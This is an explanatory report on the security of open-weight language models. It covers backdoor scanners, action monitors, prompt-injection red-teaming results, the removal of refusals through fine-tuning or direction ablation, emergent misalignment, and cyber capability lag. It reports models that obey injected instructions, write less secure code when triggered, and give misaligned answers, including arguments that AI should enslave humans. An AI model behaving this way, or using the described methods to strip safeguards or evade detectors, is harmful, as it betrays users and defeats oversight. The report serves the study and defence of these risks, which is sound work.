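Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for open-weight models that looks for three signs of a backdoor. When the trigger appears, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The model also tends to reproduce fragments of the training examples that created the backdoor, and incomplete or garbled versions of the trigger often activate it. The scanner collects text memorised by the model, searches it for strings that produce these signs, and ranks the strings as possible triggers. Its users do not need to know in advance what the backdoor does.

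According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

False alarms matter because backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 models on a website have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models. The scanner would flag about 9 backdoored models and 100 clean ones, and someone would have to investigate them all.

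The scanner works less well when a backdoor produces varied output, such as insecure code written for different tasks. Researchers planted all the backdoors in the test themselves, and an attacker who knows how a detector works may be able to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads part of the trigger directly from the weights without running the model. The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models but failed all 16 times against backdoors designed to defeat it.

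A defender may not need the exact trigger to start investigating a backdoor. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close in meaning to the trigger of a backdoored Llama 2 model. None of them activated the backdoor, but they would at least give investigators a subject to examine.

Other methods try to catch a backdoor as it activates. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers broke down the internal activity of two language models into separate features. Some of these features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, and switching off certain features suppressed the hidden behaviour. However, the researchers already knew the trigger, whereas a company examining a suspect model would not.

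Pallakonda and colleagues also tested a monitor that examines only an agent's actions. A small classifier screens each tool call, and a language model reviews the most suspicious ones in the context of the user's request. On 10,007 calls, the monitor they recommend caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would trigger about 17 false alarms. All the malicious calls were the same command in different conversations, so the test does not show how well the monitor would detect other malicious commands.

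An action monitor works equally well with open and closed models if the customer can see the tool calls. Only someone who has the model can read its weights or record its internal activity, so a customer of a closed provider has to trust the provider to do this.

Self-hosting also gives a defender a fixed copy of the model, so test results remain valid as long as nobody changes the file. But these advantages help only organisations that use them, and Pallakonda and colleagues observe that altered models on public repositories can attract thousands of downloads with little scrutiny beyond their benchmark scores.

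### Political words and insecure code

A model may also respond to a trigger that nobody planted. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

CrowdStrike ran the full published weights itself. It wrote 50 coding tasks in ten categories, such as cryptography and web development, and 121 versions of the system prompt. Most versions added an irrelevant detail about who the code was for, such as a financial institution or a group run by Uyghurs. It ran each combination of task and prompt five times, producing 30,250 answers per model. Another language model graded the security of the code. It identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy on 85 answers that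 a person also graded.

When prompts had no added details, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

This comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the rates correspond to about 68 vulnerable answers with the Tibet prompt and 48 without it. If the answers were independent, chance would produce an increase this large in one or two of 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike's broader finding is more convincing because the company reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) or Uyghurs, as well as Tibet.

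R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. In some of these, it planned a detailed solution in its chain of thought before declining. CrowdStrike saw similar effects, often stronger, in a distilled Llama version of R1. Naseh and colleagues found almost none of R1's political censorship in such distilled models, so testing for refusals would not rule out the coding problem.

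CrowdStrike could not establish the cause but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Party values may have taught it negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which then affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Alternatively, the pretraining text may have linked these subjects with lower-quality code. Researchers could look for the cause by testing the base model, the version before post-training, which DeepSeek has also published, although base models follow instructions less reliably.

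R1's behaviour partly fits the definition of a backdoor, since certain words make its code worse. But the effect is far weaker than in *SilentCall*, where the trigger worked almost every time, and there is no evidence that anyone intended it. A company that uses R1 to write software for a Tibetan or Uyghur organisation still risks getting worse code.

Closed models could have similar faults, and customers can look for them by running the same experiment through an API.

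### Whether a state has planted a backdoor

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a state planting a backdoor in a major released model. Remler argues that Chinese models spread security vulnerabilities abroad "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger", which is a claim about weak security rather than sabotage. Remler also points to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires companies to assist the intelligence services. The government could therefore demand a backdoor, but the law is not evidence that it has done so.

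The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because detectors are immature and a well-designed backdoor might stay hidden for years. But publishing a backdoored model would be risky for a state, because foreign researchers could keep the file and examine it later with better tools, and a discovery would damage trust in the country's other models.

A state that could influence a closed provider, whether Chinese or American, might find sabotage easier to hide than in an open-weight model. The provider could serve an altered model to one customer for a few days and then restore the original, and the customer would have no copy to examine.

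### Agent hijacking

Agent hijacking, which CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also calls indirect prompt injection, requires no change to the weights. It works because a language model receives its user's request and outside content, such as an email, as one stream of text, and may wrongly treat part of the email as an instruction.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested. A buyer cannot infer from the 12-fold ratio how often hijacking succeeds, because 6 per cent against 0.5 per cent gives the same ratio as 60 per cent against 5 per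 cent.

GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, did much better. For its July 2026 assessment of the model, CAISI built a simulated workplace in which agents handled email, calendar events and documents. It first used 31 publicly available attacks, choosing the most effective one for each model and situation, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

Public attacks are a weak test because developers can train against them, so CAISI also used an automated system that kept adapting its attacks to the model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, and CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

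CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' system-level safeguards switched on and the open-weight models without any. The results therefore compare what a customer gets from a closed provider with what a company gets by running the downloaded weights without adding safeguards. They do not show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves, or how GLM-5.2 would perform with good filters.

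Closed models are not always more secure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign in the agent's final reply. Every model was hijacked at least some of the time. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5 per cent) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5 per cent), both of which are closed models.

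Dziemian and colleagues then tried a selection of up to 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Weights | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without a chain of thought | Open | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 30% |
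| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |

These rates are much higher than those in the competition because each attack had already worked on at least one model. The open-weight models were generally among the weaker ones, but two closed models did worse than Kimi K2. The improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro shows how quickly such results can go out of date.

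Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. At 8.5 per cent, 11 attempts would give nearly the same chance. Real attackers would often have lower success rates than the competitors, who could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

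Open weights let attackers test attacks on a private copy of their target's model, where no provider can see the failed attempts. However, attacks developed on a weak open-weight model may not work on a strong closed one. None of the attacks selected because they succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models.

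How the organisation deploys the model also affects its security. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted material from determining its actions. A closed provider can supply part of this protection. An organisation that hosts its own model could add an action monitor like the one Pallakonda and colleagues used against backdoors.

### Unsafe files and impostor uploads

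Microsoft warns that attackers can put malware in a downloadable model's files so that loading the model runs their code on the user's computer. Conventional malware scanners are the first line of defence because this is ordinary malicious software, not a behaviour stored in the weights. Some file formats, such as safetensors, hold only numbers and basic descriptions and cannot run code when loaded, but any program that comes with the model still needs checking.

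An impostor can also upload a model under a name that resembles a well-known developer's. Users can guard against this by downloading from the developer's verified account and comparing the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer has published. A match shows that the file is the one the developer released, but that file could still contain a backdoor.

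Customers of a closed model never load its weights, so they avoid malicious model files. They may still install compromised API client software, enter confidential information on a fake website, or buy access from a reseller that secretly serves a different model. Because they don't have the weights, they can't check a file hash to confirm which model they are using.

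## How fine-tuning removes safety behaviour, and attempts to prevent it

Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals at little cost, and a company that fine-tunes a model for ordinary work can weaken them by accident. Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove and to keep dangerous knowledge out of models. At least one developer has also attacked its own model before release to find out what the model could do without safeguards.

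### Why removal is cheap

Developers add most safety behaviour in post-training. The last stage of the standard sequence, as *GradShield* (2026) describes it, is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes answers, a separate scoring model rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. A common version of the goal is to maximise:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

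The distance measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved since this stage began, and β sets the size of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because a model that moves too far can produce strange text that earns high scores. As a result, safety training leaves most of the model unchanged. A model trained to decline questions about nerve agents still contains the chemistry it learned in pretraining, but its most likely answer is now a refusal.

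Later fine-tuning can reverse that change. Its usual goal is to minimise:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, N is the number of training examples, xᵢ is the prompt in example i, and yᵢ is the answer the trainer wants. The term p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) is the probability that the model gives that answer. L falls as the model becomes more likely to give the wanted answers.

The formula has no term for the model's earlier training. If none of the new examples shows a refusal, training can weaken the model's refusals without increasing L. If the examples show the model complying with harmful requests, weakening the refusals lowers L. The trainer only has to make the model more likely to use dangerous knowledge it already has.

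Safety training also tends to be shallow. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that it mostly changes a model's probabilities for the first few tokens of an answer. If an answer starts without a refusal, the model continues much as it would have before safety training. A small change to how answers begin can therefore have a large effect on safety.

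Early experiments showed that fine-tuning can remove safety training with little money or data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another that undid safety training with only about 100 examples. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites a more recent method that needs a single prompt and leaves the model about as useful as before.

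### Refusal as a direction

Researchers can also look for refusal inside a model. A model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers, which change from one layer of the model to the next. A "direction" is a pattern across such a list, in which some numbers go up together while others go down. A model can have more or less activity along a direction, depending on how strongly that pattern is present in the list.

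Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each, they found one direction in the model's internal activations that was closely linked to refusal. Suppressing activity along this direction made the models answer harmful requests that they would normally decline, with little effect on their other abilities. When the researchers added activity along it, the models refused even harmless requests.

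This helps explain why removing refusals need not make a model less capable. If refusal depends on one narrow pattern of activity, someone can disable that pattern and leave almost everything else unchanged. They can make the change permanent by editing the weights, often called abliteration, without training the model on harmful answers.

Later analyses cited in *Fool's Gold* found that refusal in newer models involves several directions, some specific to particular kinds of harmful request. Refusals are still not secure, because people who alter models have adapted their methods to use several directions or to account for a model's design.

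The same research found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model that no longer refuses may therefore still distinguish a question about poisoning a reservoir from one about cleaning it. *Fool's Gold* bases an unusual defence on this finding. The defence aims to deceive the attacker by changing what the model says once its refusals are gone, rather than to protect the refusals themselves. However, a false answer to a dangerous question could also mislead a legitimate researcher, who has no way of knowing that it is a decoy.

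### Losing safety by accident

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a few deliberately harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that ordinary fine-tuning could weaken it too. They fine-tuned two models on a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers, then tested them with harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for a small Llama 2 model, and from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

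One likely reason is that the training examples always showed the model doing what the user asked. Such training rewards helpfulness and includes no examples of refusal. Adding some safety examples reduced the loss of safety behaviour but did not fully prevent it.

Both models are now old, but the problem persists. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) refers to studies in which training on maths problems broke a model's safeguards and training on creative writing weakened its safeguards on medical advice. *GradShield* discusses research showing that some harmless examples weaken safeguards more than others. A company therefore can't tell whether its training data is safe just by checking that the subject is harmless.

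Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning removes safety behaviour. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that a model's safety depends heavily on a small set of directions in which its weights can change. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, measured directions in the model's activity. Changing the weights in most directions hardly affects safety, but even a small change in a sensitive direction can seriously damage it. Fine-tuning for an unrelated task barely moves the weights in the sensitive directions at first, which creates what the paper calls an "illusion of safety". As training continues, the path of the weights can curve towards those directions.

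A simplified calculation shows why a short trial run could mislead a company. Suppose that movement in a sensitive direction starts from zero and speeds up steadily, and that the damage grows with the square of the distance moved:

distance ≈ ½at²

damage ≈ ½λ × distance² = ⅛λa²t⁴

Here t is the amount of training, a is the rate at which the movement speeds up, and λ is the model's sensitivity in that direction. Doubling the training would multiply the damage by 16. Real training won't follow this formula exactly, especially over long runs, but a model could pass a safety test early in fine-tuning and fail it later.

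*Safety Subspaces Are Not Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the idea of a separate safety region. It found that the parts of a model that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour. The two papers agree that fine-tuning can easily damage safety, but they have different implications for preventing it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes methods that identify the weights or directions most important for safety and limit how fine-tuning can change them. If safety and usefulness overlap as much as Ponkshe and colleagues found, these methods will sometimes limit how well the model learns the fine-tuning task.

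Companies can also misread their test results. A model badly damaged by fine-tuning may appear safe only because it can no longer write a useful answer to anything, so companies should read safety scores alongside tests of ability. Companies probably more often miss a real loss of safety, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often fail to detect losses caused by well-meaning users. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model should repeat the safety tests on its own version rather than rely on the original developer's published results.

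### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model malicious in ways that have little to do with its new training examples. This effect, called emergent misalignment, came up earlier as a possible reason why DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including dangerous advice and arguments that AI should enslave humans. An open-weight Qwen model showed the same effect, though less strongly.

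Insecure code alone did not cause the misalignment. In a control experiment, users in the training examples asked for the same kind of code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and the model trained on these examples did not become misaligned. The original model seems to have learned something more general from its examples, such as to behave like an assistant that deceives people.

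Emergent misalignment is distinct from the loss of refusals. Betley and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on insecure code with one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused harmful requests much more often but gave more misaligned answers to innocent questions. A company that tests only for refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

The two effects also tend to harm different people. Someone planning a crime wants a model that follows instructions, and has little use for one that unpredictably gives bad advice. Emergent misalignment is likely to harm mainly the organisation that fine-tuned the model and its customers.

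Because fine-tuning easily changes a model's behaviour, it can also repair the damage. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred good examples could largely realign a misaligned model. This helps a company that notices the fault and wants to fix it.

### What removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost

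The best evidence on a current model comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 can build some working cyberattacks without human help. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own safeguarded Claude models.

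The Anthropic team also removed the refusals from GLM-5.3's weights. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Computing used by Anthropic | About 2,200 processor-hours, or $4,400 |
| Anthropic's estimate for an experienced team | About 600 processor-hours, or $1,200 |
| Clearly harmful requests refused before removal | Over 90% |
| Clearly harmful requests refused after removal | 2–12% |
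| Effect on answers to science questions | No drop |

In the simulated attack scenarios, the altered model complied every time.

These sums are tiny compared with the cost of training a large model. Even Meta's much older Llama 2 models took about 1,500 times as much processor time to train.

Most people who want a model with its safety behaviour removed don't have to pay for the removal, because only one person has to do the work and upload the result. Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. The main expense for everyone else is running the model, which is too large for a laptop and needs data-centre hardware that users can rent by the hour.

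Science questions measure hacking ability only indirectly, so the lack of a drop in scores does not prove that the altered model was just as good at building cyberattacks. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. But Anthropic's central finding is consistent with the work on earlier models. CAISI also wrote of GLM-5.3's predecessor that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are.

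Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. But Fasano and colleagues describe the model as released "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk suggests both accounts could be true, since any refusals Z.AI added during the delay turned out to be removable.

Tests that use only prompts can make open-weight models look safer than they are. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The most effective jailbreak tended to make the model's answers less detailed. However, CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could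 misuse the model.

Refusals can also fail without any tampering. GLM-5.2 never refused during ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, probably because none was openly malicious. Security researchers do the same work for good reasons, and a prompt often doesn't show what the user intends to do with the result.

### Fine-tuning services for closed models

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that people have also abused the fine-tuning services that some companies offer for their closed models. But the altered model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider has several chances to detect and stop the abuse.

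| Stage | Fine-tuning service for a closed model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training examples | Provider can screen them and reject the job | Only the user needs to see them |
| Finishing the altered model | Provider can test it before the customer uses it | User decides whether to test it |
| Using the model | Provider can filter and log requests and answers | Only the host can do this |
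| Discovering abuse | Provider can delete the altered model and close the account | Nobody can recall the copies |

Screening training examples is not enough. Every economics answer that Graham and colleagues used to shift GPT-4.1's political views had passed OpenAI's moderation checks, and harmless examples can unintentionally weaken refusals. Testing the altered model is more reliable because it checks for the harmful behaviour directly, but it can cover only some of the requests customers might make.

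A provider can also keep its filters running around the altered model. Anthropic's automated systems check what users ask Claude for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and the company can ban offenders, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). If fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, such a filter may still block a harmful request. These measures can limit further harm, but they cannot recover what a customer obtained before the provider noticed, and a banned customer may open another account.

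### Tamper-resistant training

Developers can try to build refusals that survive further training. *GradShield* groups defences against harmful fine-tuning by when they apply. Some change the model before anyone fine-tunes it, while others change the fine-tuning process or repair the model afterwards. A closed provider can use all three kinds. For an open-weight model, only changes made before release can stop a hostile user, who has no reason to adopt a safer training process or repair the model later.

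Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed a well-known method of this kind in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attempt to remove the safeguards and adjusted the weights so that the attempt would achieve less. In simplified form, the goal is to minimise:

loss of ordinary ability + λ × harmfulness after a simulated attack

The developer uses λ to set how much ability to give up for resistance to tampering. The team tested the method on a small Llama 3 model and reported that its safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, each step being one update of the weights. Earlier safeguards had usually failed much sooner. The protected model lost some general ability.

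A few months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes to an attack could defeat safeguards that had looked durable in the original tests. In some cases, repeating the attack with a different random starting point was enough. They concluded that evaluations of such defences can easily mislead.

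*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks still defeat defences meant to stop fine-tuning from removing safety behaviour. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why these defences weaken as training continues.

Defences are also hard to compare because research teams test them in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis" in the evaluation of tamper resistance, with studies using different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. Its own standard tests cover 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, and include harmless fine-tuning as well as deliberate attacks. *Fool's Gold* points out that studies also rarely state whether a model was allowed to reason before answering, although this can change whether an attack succeeds.

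Open-weight models are difficult to defend because the developer has to choose a defence before release, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like, try many methods in private and use techniques invented years later. A defence that stops nine out of ten methods may therefore only delay attackers.

Making removal more expensive could still help. If tamper-resistant training raised the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals tenfold, from $4,400 to $44,000, many hobbyists would give up. A government or well-funded criminal group would not, and if one of them published the altered model, hobbyists could download it. The defence would be more useful against people who never share their work, and in the weeks after a release, when defenders are trying to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

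### Filtering dangerous material from pretraining

A developer can also try to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. An attacker who removes the refusals would then gain little, because the model would not contain the information.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some models, they first filtered out training documents containing knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

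The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier defences added after pretraining. Teaching a model a new subject takes far more training than removing its refusals to discuss one it has already learned. An attacker also needs suitable text, which may be hard to obtain.

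But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion used to train each model. The experiment shows that filtering makes an attack much harder, but it doesn't show that an attack is impossible. An attacker with a large collection of specialist documents and enough computing power could fine-tune a model on more text than the researchers did.

The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. An agent that can search the web may therefore find material missing from its training data and explain it to the user. Filtering gives the most protection when the information is also hard to find elsewhere.

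Researchers have more recently looked for alternatives to deleting whole documents, since a filter can miss dangerous material or remove useful text. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained small models so that knowledge of a chosen subject would collect in a particular set of weights, which they then erased. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after an older method that tries to remove knowledge from a model once it is trained. The study used ordinary biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and models far smaller than GLM-5.3, so the result may not carry over to leading models.

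Filtering is much less suitable for preventing cyberattacks. Knowledge about dangerous biological viruses is a small and fairly distinct part of what a general assistant needs. But finding flaws in programs depends on the same skills as writing or repairing programs, so a developer could not remove those skills without making the model worse at coding. According to Axios, Z.AI instead had GLM-5.3 practise finding software vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Removing hacking guides from its pretraining text would not have undone that training.

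### Adversarial fine-tuning before release

Because safeguards may not last, a developer can test how dangerous a model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests.

Besides removing the refusals, the team fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve hacking challenges as a coding agent. The team wanted to imitate an attacker with considerable skill and computing power, because a test that makes only a weak attempt to misuse a model will underestimate the risk.

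The fine-tuned versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, they increased the biological capabilities available to the public only slightly, if at all. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This kind of test measures the result of an attack and does not protect the model, so there is no number of training steps that gpt-oss "withstood". It helps the developer decide whether to publish the weights, so it is useful only before that decision is made.

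The result also depends on how well the developer imitates future attackers. OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than most criminals, so its tests may have overestimated what they could do with the model in 2025. But people can keep improving a downloaded model for years, using better training methods and tools that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests. The comparison with other open-weight models is also dated. GLM-5.3 is much more capable than the models available in August 2025, so a finding that gpt-oss added little to the risk is almost no evidence about the risk from newer releases.

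Outside evaluators do not always test how a model behaves once its refusals are removed. CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of closed models when it measured what they could do, but it left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place. Anthropic did test GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, but it published the results a month after Z.AI had released the weights. Developers could run the simplest version of this test themselves before releasing a model. Judging by Anthropic's figures, removing the refusals from a model like GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars, plus the cost of repeating the safety tests. Training the model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did, would cost more but would give a better estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

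## How much misuse of open models adds to what closed models already allow

Anyone can remove GLM-5.3's refusals for a few thousand dollars, but the risk its release adds depends on what attackers could already do with closed models, older open-weight models and ordinary hacking tools.

Marginal risk is easiest to estimate for cyberattacks. Evaluators can give a model a real software flaw or a simulated company network and check whether its attack works. They can't safely test a biological attack this way, so there is much less evidence about that risk.

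### What attackers already had

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the bugs found by Mythos, Anthropic's restricted hacking model, without using such a model.

Attackers use closed models too. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites cases Anthropic documented, including an espionage campaign in which AI agents did much of the work. Saxe argues that private use would change criminal hacking. A gang that runs GLM-5.2 on its own computers can have agents work through each stage of a break-in without a provider watching.

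Open-weight models are also often cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The $39 saved by using GLM-5.2 would matter little in an attack on a bank but would add up across attacks on thousands of small businesses. Low prices are not unique to open-weight models, however, because closed providers could also charge less.

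A release therefore adds risk mainly through people whom closed providers would have refused, caught or priced out.

### Capability lag

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Evaluators estimate it by finding the earliest closed model with a similar score and comparing release dates:

capability lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the matching closed model

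GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's shorter hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders who have the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before open models give everyone the same ability without safeguards. How much this helps depends on how quickly they fix the flaws.

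A hypothetical example shows how these factors interact. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that a new closed model can find 1,000 exploitable flaws in widely used software, and that defenders fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month. An equally capable open-weight model then comes out. It gives 200 people the means to attack who could not have misused the closed model, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of exploiting any given flaw that is still there. The expected number of added attacks is:

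added attacks = N × p × F × (1 − r)ᴸ

Here N is the number of new attackers, p is each attacker's chance of exploiting a given flaw, F is the original number of flaws, r is the share fixed each month and L is the lag in months.

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 184 attacks | 174 attacks | 163 attacks |
| 10% | 131 attacks | 96 attacks | 70 attacks |
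| 20% | 82 attacks | 42 attacks | 21 attacks |

If defenders fix 10 per cent of the flaws each month, shortening the lag from ten months to four nearly doubles the added attacks. The lag matters less if they fix only 2 per cent a month. The same change then increases the added attacks by about an eighth, because most of the flaws are still there in either case.

The number of new attackers matters just as much. If closed providers' safeguards were so weak that 100 of the 200 people could already have attacked, every figure in the table would halve. The example also leaves out that developers keep writing software with new flaws, that one attacker can share a working exploit with thousands of others, and that defenders can use the open-weight model themselves.

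### The tests of GLM-5.2

AISI published its estimate in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from work a data analyst could do to work that needs a security expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on simulated networks. The main test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, and it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

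AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks and a model can stall for different reasons. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may lose track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

The gap between open-weight and closed models may not keep narrowing. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps, which is little evidence of how soon an open-weight model would match the newer ones.

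CAISI completed its own assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. One of its two tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and it scores points for capabilities ranging from triggering a crash to running any code on the target. The other test, CTF Archive, consists of hacking puzzles.

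| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF Archive | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

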